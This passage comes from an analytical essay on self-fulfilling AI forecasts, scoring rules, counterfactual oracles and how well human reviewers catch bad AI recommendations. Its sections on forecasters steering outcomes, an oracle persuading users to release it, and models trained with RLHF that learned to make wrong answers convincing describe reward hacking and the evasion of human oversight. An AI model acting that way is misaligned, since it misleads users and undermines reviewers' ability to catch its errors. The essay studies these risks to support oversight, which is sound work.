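He didn't claim that any particular failure was certain. One reply to Bur was that a tool would choose its answer separately from how it presents that answer. For instance, the tool could fix its prediction first, then pick the explanation that brings the reader's beliefs closest to that prediction. The tool would then gain nothing by making its report to the patient come true. However, the prediction leaves out the effect of the explanation, so it can be wrong for the same reason as the travel time on the A9 diversion.

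### A forecast that causes a bank run

The same problem arises when the report is a single number. Suppose a bank fails with probability 0.08 if the announced risk is below 0.1. If the announced risk is 0.1 or more, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.97. Announcements of 0.08 and 0.97 would both be accurate.

A common way to score forecasts is the squared error, where the outcome counts as 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it doesn't. If the forecaster announces f and the real probability is then p, the expected squared error is

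(p − f)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is zero for both accurate announcements. The second term is 0.08 × 0.92, or 0.074, for the calm forecast and 0.97 × 0.03, or 0.029, for the alarming one. A forecaster that selects its reports for accuracy therefore announces 0.97 and causes the panic.

The forecaster chooses the alarming forecast because a near-certain failure is easier to predict than a probable survival. It needs no interest in the bank, because it chooses by how predictable each outcome is, regardless of how good that outcome is. If the bank had a 0.01 probability of failing after a calm forecast, that forecast's expected error would be 0.0099, and the same forecaster would announce calm.

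*Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) recounts the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a false rumour of insolvency causes a run that brings down a sound bank. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought the subject into machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences its own target, and a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the outcomes that its own use produces. Both bank forecasts are stable in this sense. A performatively optimal model has the lowest error once its influence on outcomes is taken into account, and only the forecast of 0.97 is optimal.

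Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also called *Performative Prediction*, distinguish learning from steering. A forecaster can predict well by learning how depositors behave or by steering them into behaving predictably. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) warns against treating the whole field as a restatement of Goodhart's law. The bank example is a case of Goodhart's law as well as performative prediction, because accuracy is only a proxy for how much good a forecast does.

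Checking forecasts against later results may not reveal the harm they cause. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) studies this problem in medicine. If doctors withhold a treatment that would have helped patients with a poor forecast, those patients do worse and the forecast looks right.

### When the best-scoring forecast is wrong

The forecaster has been accurate so far, but *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that it usually won't be when its report can influence the outcome. A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's real belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if only the real belief does. Squared error is proper as long as the forecast can't influence the event. When it can, every strictly proper rule has cases in which a false forecast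 scores better than the only accurate one.

Suppose a bank's risk of failure is 0.1 plus a fifth of the announced risk. The only accurate announcement is 0.125, and its expected squared error is 0.109. Announcing a risk of zero lowers the expected error to 0.1, even though the bank's actual risk is then 0.1. Even slightly understating the risk lowers the expected error, because the inaccuracy adds only the square of a small number, while the unavoidable error p(1 − p) falls roughly in proportion to the understatement as the real risk p falls.

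In a bank-run example by Oesterheld and colleagues, depositors react more gradually than in the example above, and the real risk of failure matches the announced risk at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Announcing 0.1 or 0.9 gives an expected squared error of 0.09. Announcing certain failure makes the real risk 0.946 and gives an expected squared error of 0.054, so the forecast with the lowest expected error causes a panic and also overstates the risk of failure.

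Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes each. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the real probabilities, in straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers. The simulated reactions were linear, so this figure is only a rough guide to real forecasts.

Better scoring rules help in some cases. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) presents a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in a particular model of yes-or-no forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for two outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, some rule makes the error as small as one likes. That rule must reward accuracy enormously more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small. If several forecasts would come true if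 reported, even the two-outcome rules still favour either the highest or the lowest of them.

Another approach is to stop selecting forecasts for their effects. The forecaster publishes a number, observes how often banks fail, moves its number to the observed frequency, and publishes again. At each update it treats the observed failure rate as fixed. If it starts at 0.05, 8 percent of such banks fail and it settles at 0.08. If it starts at 0.5, 97 percent fail and it settles at 0.97. The starting point determines the result because the procedure neither seeks nor avoids the panic. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning methods ends up at stable forecasts, which may come with or without a panic.

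### Forecasts for options that nobody takes

A planner's display usually contains a prediction for each of several actions. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, explain why such conditional forecasts are attractive. Suppose a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large Covid-19 outbreak is above one half, and the outbreak happens only if there is no distancing, in which case it always happens. No single forecast can then be correct, but two forecasts, one with distancing and one without, can both be correct as long as they affect the outbreak only through the government's decision.

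Scoring the pair of forecasts is harder, because only the forecast for the chosen option can be checked against an outcome. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work, one option succeeds with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.25, and the user takes whichever has the better forecast. Honest forecasts lead the user to the first option, with an expected squared error of 0.25. If the forecaster lowers the first forecast to 0.2, the user takes the second option, and the expected error falls to about 0.19. The score then depends only on the second forecast, which is correct, so the false forecast isn't penalized. A route planner scored on accuracy could likewise predict a jam on a road whose traffic is hard to forecast, sending everyone down a road whose traffic is easier to forecast.

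Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule works in all such settings, and they offer two remedies. The first rewards the forecaster with the user's utility from the result. The forecaster then gains by leading her to the best option, but it can do so with false forecasts, which is Yudkowsky's objection to scoring reports by how good the result is. The second remedy adds a reward for accuracy that is smaller than the difference in expected utility between any two options. This makes the forecast for the chosen option correct, but the forecasts for the others can still be false. Both remedies also require someone to write down the user's utility function correctly.

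Their other remedy is to subtract an estimate of the unavoidable error, p(1 − p), from the squared error. Forecasts of 0.08 and 0.97 then both score zero, so the forecaster gains nothing by causing a panic. To make the estimate, the user needs at least two comparable outcomes for each option that people take, but a bank that fails or survives once provides only one. The score also no longer determines which of the two forecasts to announce.

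*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes scoring two forecasters against each other, so that one gains only what the other loses. Neither then benefits from steering the user toward a more predictable option, because that would help the other forecaster too. The method assumes that the forecasters have the same information, and its only test so far was in a toy environment.

### An oracle scored only when nobody reads it

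An oracle, in this literature, is an AI system that only answers questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a counterfactual oracle, which works as follows:

1. The oracle writes its answer.
2. With a small probability, a random event called an erasure hides the answer from everyone.
3. After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it.
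4. Without an erasure, the oracle's turn ends with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

The reward is R = I · S(F, o), where F is the quantity in question, o is the answer, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise. The answer can earn a reward only when nobody reads it, and an unread answer can't change F. The best answer is therefore the expected value of F given an erasure.

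Suppose depositors who see no forecast stay calm, so the bank's risk is 0.08. After an erasure, an answer of 0.97 would have an expected squared error of 0.87, against 0.074 for an answer of 0.08. The oracle therefore answers 0.08, which is still accurate when depositors read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed the worst about the system's abilities, including that some answer would persuade its users to release it. Such an answer would bring the oracle no reward, because its turn is over before anyone reads it. The argument assumes that the system maximises only this reward and can't corrupt the automatic scoring.

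The design has several drawbacks. If one answer in 100 is erased, people lose that answer, and the oracle gets no feedback from the other 99. A machine also has to be able to check the answers. Asking whether a treatment works is useful only if, after an erasure, someone tries the treatment and records the result.

This last condition makes the design a poor fit for planners. A plan that works only if people read it can't succeed after an erasure. People could instead list the candidates themselves and arrange to test them whenever an answer is hidden. But if they asked about 1,000 treatments and chose the one with the highest estimate, the optimizer's curse would apply to the oracle's answers as it does to any other estimates.

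The method also stops working if people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle's best answer then describes a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, which may change the outcome. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) builds the oracle as a planner that can only display answers, and gives the same warning about people who routinely consult another oracle when the screen stays blank.

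Even when everything works, the answer describes a world in which nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 unread therefore earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. (The only forecast that would have come true for that company is 10.5.)

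How much this matters depends on why someone is asking. A government deciding whether to act on an epidemic needs to know how many people will fall ill if it does nothing, and the counterfactual answer is close to that. But the counterfactual answer is wrong for an investor who wants to know next year's actual profit.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle to a short list of safe answers, and people always read the one it picks. This rules out long persuasive messages, but it wouldn't protect the bank. If someone asked whether the bank will fail, a "yes" alone could start the run. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against asking such an oracle any question where giving an answer can make that answer likely to come true.

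### Who chooses among self-fulfilling forecasts?

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) rejects counterfactual questions because their premise is false as soon as someone reads the answer. The alternative is to ask for a forecast that will remain accurate once people have read it. But several forecasts may meet that condition, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) acknowledges that even a purely predictive AI could then in effect choose freely among them.

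Bengio and colleagues would give that choice to separate code. They propose to train a predictor on a fixed set of data, so nothing that happens after its release can reward or penalise it. Developers also may not use later outcomes to choose between saved versions of the predictor. The predictor estimates what would follow from each possible announcement, and ordinary code then picks among the forecasts that would come true, using written rules that outsiders can audit. One possible rule picks the forecast with the lowest predicted harm, which for the bank is 0.08. Reports are still selected for their effects, but people can read and correct the rule that selects them. The rule also needs a definition of harm, which can leave things out like any other utility function.

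Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, multiplied by the factor by which training could increase that share. They argue that both numbers are small, which would make a dangerous predictor unlikely, but they have not measured either. They give requirements for turning ordinary text into the labelled statements that the predictor learns from, but not a finished method. The guarantee does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

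Heitzig would remove the choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities. The set starts with the risk if the oracle gives no answer. The oracle adds the risk that would follow from announcing that number, then the risks that would follow from announcing any part of the set so far, and continues until nothing new appears. Some cases take infinitely many steps, which a computer can approximate. A smallest set of this kind always exists, so the oracle has nothing to choose.

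If silence leaves the bank's risk at 0.08, the set contains only 0.08. But suppose rumours have already raised the risk under silence to 0.2, and announcing 0.2 would start a run and raise the risk to 0.97. A simpler version of the method, which reports intervals, would then answer "between 0.2 and 0.97". Publishing that would probably start the run too, even though the oracle did not choose the panic.

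Someone also has to decide which set to ask for. In Heitzig's main example, a founder asks how likely her company is to succeed. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be self-fulfilling, and her chance is 0.4 if no forecast is published. The smallest set contains 0.1 but not 0.8 or 0.9, while a variant that includes every self-fulfilling forecast runs from 0.1 to 0.9. Heitzig, who discloses that the AI model Claude Opus 5 helped produce the text, leaves open which set is better and how to estimate the effects of announcements that nobody makes, since outcomes can be observed only for the published one. The auditable code of Bengio and colleagues needs the same estimates, because it must compare the forecast it publishes with the ones it withholds.

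## How well do people catch a bad recommendation?

Judging a reviewer takes two numbers. Her catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations she rejects, and her false rejection rate is the share of right ones she rejects. A reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate but makes the planner useless.

Suppose a share w of the recommendations are wrong. Acting on a wrong one does harm H, acting on a right one brings a gain G, and nothing happens after a rejection. With a catch rate of c and a false rejection rate of f, reviewing beats accepting everything if

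w · c · H > (1 − w) · f · G.

Suppose 1 recommendation in 20 is wrong, and reviewers catch 65 percent of the wrong ones (c) but also reject 10 percent of the right ones (f). Reviewing then helps overall only if a wrong recommendation does at least 2.9 times as much harm as a right one does good. If reviewers catch half as many of the wrong ones, the ratio has to be at least 5.8.

### Errors that survive selection

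A reviewer's catch rate depends on which errors she sees. Suppose 80 percent of flawed plans have an obvious flaw, which she catches 95 percent of the time, and the other 20 percent have a subtle one, which she catches 20 percent of the time. In a random sample of flawed plans, she would catch about 80 percent (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2), the rate assumed in the earlier reviewer example.

Now suppose the planner's scorer was trained on human judgements and gives low scores to 95 percent of the plans with obvious flaws. Of every 100 flawed plans, only 4 with obvious flaws and 20 with subtle ones can still reach the top. If all 24 are equally likely to do so, the reviewer catches 32.5 percent of the flawed plans she sees, although she is as careful as before.

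Selection can also make errors easier to catch. For example, anyone watching Bakshi and Bose's robot arm would have noticed when it raised its hand and stayed there. Reviewers catch fewer errors when they tend to miss the same things as the scorer, which is likely if the scorer learned from people like them.

Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, studied a similar effect in models that answer questions about images. Five volunteers judged each claim about an image, and each had 20 seconds to do so. An error counted as obvious if at least four of them caught it, and as elusive if at most two caught it or three did so slowly. Calling a cloudy sky cloudless was an obvious error, while calling a boat wooden when the picture doesn't show what it is made of was an elusive one.

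Training one model for accuracy cut its error rate from 47 to 19 percent on the questions with obvious errors, but only from 67 to 43 percent on the questions with elusive errors. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, elusive errors would account for 59 percent of the model's mistakes before training and 69 percent after. The training rewarded only correct answers, so the remaining errors can become harder to catch even when nobody rewards persuasiveness.

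Most studies of AI advice test people on mistakes that researchers planted or that a model made when answering each question once. Unlike a planner's mistakes, these weren't chosen over thousands of other candidates for their high predicted utility, so the studies may overstate how often people would catch a planner's bad recommendations.

### Doctors who can overrule the advice

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both kinds of failure. They asked 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering, physicians saw the answer from CORA, an assistant that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

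When physicians had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases (64.6 percent) and gave in to the wrong advice in the other 17. When they had been wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer 64.3 percent of the time.

These rates leave out the questions that the physician and CORA both got wrong. The study's counts imply 44 such cases, so CORA was wrong in 92 decisions in total. Physicians had the right answer in 48 of those before they saw the advice and in 31 afterwards.

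Physicians abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one citation supported CORA's wrong answer, and in 2 of 25 when they thought none did. They also adopted right advice more often when they saw support for it (76.9 percent of the time) than when they didn't (34 percent). Trusting a supported answer was reasonable on average, since CORA was right on 93 percent of the questions where most raters saw support and on 66 percent of the others. But Chanda and colleagues didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so the citations may not have caused all of these differences. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it.

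Review worked much better in a randomised trial of lung pathology. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes eight pathologists who read the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and adopting the wrong prediction was counted as harmful in 12 of them. In 477 readings, a diagnosis that had been wrong without AI was right with it. The share of wrong advice accepted may be higher than 12 in 120, because that count seems to leave out pathologists who would have made the same mistake alone. The result is still good, probably in part because pathologists can examine the tissue themselves. A person reviewing a plan usually can't see directly what it will do.

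### Expertise and explanations

Experience helps, but it doesn't make people immune. In an older study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the system's credibility. After that, 12 of the next 40 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that readers rated correctly:

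| Readers | Baseline | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The researchers planted the errors, and the suggestions didn't come from a working product, so the figures may not carry over to a clinic. But the readers saw ten correct suggestions first, which is similar to how people come to trust a planner that has worked well for them. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which tested AI assistance with 101 generalist physicians, also notes that an accurate model can make people more likely to accept its errors without noticing them.

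People defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education. The article also reports a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

This may be why explanations have such mixed effects. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations led people to accept more wrong advice. Explanations had the opposite effect when checking the AI's output was easy compared with solving the problem alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the recommendations didn't remove the effect.

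An explanation is easiest to check when it refers to something specific. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a user study, pairs each faulty plan with an explanation that identifies the condition the plan violates. For example, a plan might tell a robot to leave room 1 when the robot is in room 3. But a program can write such an explanation only after it has found the fault, so it can't provide one for the dangerous plans, whose faults it has missed.

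A good plan can also fail when a program carries it out. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people worked with a language model that wrote plans for everyday tasks and then executed them. Of 717 tasks with a high-quality plan, 235 (33%) still ended in a wrong result. In about half of these failures, the model supplied a wrong detail for one of the actions, and in most of the others it failed to produce a valid action. A reviewer who correctly approved all of these plans would not have prevented the failures.

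### Wrong answers trained to win approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, came closer to testing reviewers on selected errors. They trained language models to score well with a stand-in for human approval, then asked people to judge answers from before and after the training. For questions about a long story, 35 evaluators had the text in front of them and three minutes per answer. For programming problems, ten students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer. The comparison covers only problems that both versions got wrong:

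| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Predicted judgements on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely changed how often the models were right. On the story questions, it made the arguments for wrong answers more consistent and their invented evidence more convincing. Wrong programs became harder to read and sometimes passed all three to five tests that a student wrote, whereas before the training they typically failed the first one. The students spent slightly longer on the programs from after the training and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't trying less hard.

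In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reported serious problems in that paper's code. During training, the program cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the stories at all. Under those conditions, a model can learn to sound right without learning to be right. Wen's team replied that limited information is part of a realistic setup.

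Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the second row of the table with full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. With the newer model and the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking still disappeared, so the original result depends on details of the setup. They didn't rerun the other two settings or repeat the human evaluation. In programming, they found that the program had cut off about 30 percent of the problem descriptions, a milder version of the same fault.

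Their criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training on human feedback makes models misleading. It affects a narrower conclusion about planners less. A scorer that can't see the story can reward an answer only for how plausible it looks, and people accepted far more of the wrong answers such a scorer favoured. Most scorers have more information, so the usual drop in the catch rate is probably smaller than the 18 to 24 points in the table. The training also shaped the arguments that the evaluators read, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of selecting the answer from the effect of selecting the report.

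### Do people and AI do better together?

If reviewers caught most wrong advice and rejected little right advice, a person working with an AI system would usually do better than either the person or the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments to test whether this happens. In over 95 percent of the systems, the AI gave input and a person then made the final decision, as with a display-only interface.

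People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. But they did worse, by 0.23, than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better at the task than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

One group of researchers used the same design for several tasks. The AI was 73 percent accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People alone scored 55 percent on the reviews and 81 percent on the birds. With the AI's help, they scored 69 percent on the reviews, worse than the AI alone, and 90 percent on the birds, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That would be a problem for Karnofsky's proposal, because a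 planner is most useful where it plans better than people do, and people would be worse at judging when to trust it there.

The same pattern appears with newer systems. For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had AI agents collect experiments on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first review. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the combination fell short of the better of the two by 0.35. The team checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so mistakes in the data could remain.

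The two reviews differ on explanations. In the 2024 review, explanations made no significant difference. In the update, people gained more from AI when it gave explanations, although the studies with explanations may also differ in other ways.

An average like this counts all mistakes equally. A reviewer who blocks five good plans to stop one disaster lowers the average accuracy, but she may well be worth having. Whether she is depends on H and G in the inequality at the start of this section, which these experiments don't measure.

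### Review under load

Reviewers also have limited time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that output per engineer should double with the help of AI. The company counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they are merged. By April 2026, each active developer was submitting 2.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The company as a whole was submitting 3.1 times as many, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

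People reviewed 68 percent of changes, down from 89 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Human reviewers left written comments on about 21 percent of changes, down from 39 percent. The drop in human review and the growth in volume together imply that roughly nine times as many changes went through without human review. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three changes a month but approved twice as many as before without comment.

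Yet the usual measures of quality barely changed. The merge rate went from 91 to 85 percent, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, and the share of changes that undo earlier ones fell slightly.

Neither figure measures the share of bad changes that reviewers catch. Suppose 10 percent of changes are bad. Reviewers who reject 90 percent of the bad changes and none of the good ones merge 91 percent of all changes. Reviewers who reject 9 percent of all changes at random also merge 91 percent, but they catch only 9 percent of the bad ones.

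The share of reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, reflects only faults that somebody noticed and chose to undo, and a rapid rise in new submissions dilutes it. He and colleagues acknowledge that both measures miss many defects, and that developers may have used AI for safer changes. They conclude only that quality didn't drop suddenly, which the evidence supports. The study can't show whether reviewers caught the same share of bad changes as before or whether AI wrote fewer bad ones.

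### Making review stronger

One remedy is to have people decide before they see the advice. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. Dermatologists in the CORA study also decided first, but they still abandoned 17 of 48 right answers after seeing CORA's advice. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many they would have abandoned if they hadn't decided first. CORA's errors were also ordinary mistakes rather than errors selected by a search for high predicted utility.

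Deciding first also gives the reviewer an alternative that the planner didn't choose, unlike a list of the planner's own top plans. Comparing alternatives side by side should help more if one is current practice or a plan by people who haven't seen the planner's. Taking part in the planning may also make people more critical. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, users who took part were less confident in the plan than those who left it to the model, but lower confidence helps only if people lose confidence mainly in bad plans.

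Showing people the AI's confidence has a weaker record. The 2024 review found no significant benefit from it, and presumably few of the errors in those experiments came from a long search. A planner's confidence in its top plan is also likely to be inflated, as the plan's score is. The success rate of plans it has displayed before would be more useful. If it gave 100 of them a 90 percent chance of success and only 60 succeeded, the reviewer should use 60 percent as the estimate for a new plan rated at 90.

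Developers can also train a model so that fewer of its errors are hard to see. Pang and colleagues penalised wrong answers more heavily on questions where people had been bad at catching the error. In the model described earlier, this raised accuracy on the elusive questions to 65 percent, compared with 57 percent after ordinary accuracy training. In a blinded test with ten participants and 100 errors from each version of the model, people caught 70 percent of the original model's errors. They caught a larger share of the errors that remained after the new training, and did so faster. This test is more relevant to planners than most because it used errors that survived training. But the penalties came from a fixed set of questions, and people may miss kinds of error that the set doesn't include.

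Measuring the predicted outcome independently would avoid relying on the reviewer's impression. The students in the experiment by Wen and colleagues did this by writing their own tests, but the results show that such measurements can miss errors that training selected for. Training had rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, and the students also wrote easy tests. One wrong program from the trained model passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27 percent of the official ones. The earlier model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58 percent of the official tests but failed its evaluator's first test. A larger and more varied set of tests would have easily exposed the worse program. The measurement therefore has to cover things that the planner's score didn't reward.

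A small, reversible trial is a stronger check because it tests what a plan does rather than relying on anyone's prediction. If a flawed plan visibly fails in 5 percent of cases, a trial on 60 cases has a 95 percent chance of showing at least one failure. That chance drops to 6 percent if the plan fails in only 1 case in 1,000. Picking the best of many trial results also favours lucky plans and plans whose harm appears only after the trial ends.
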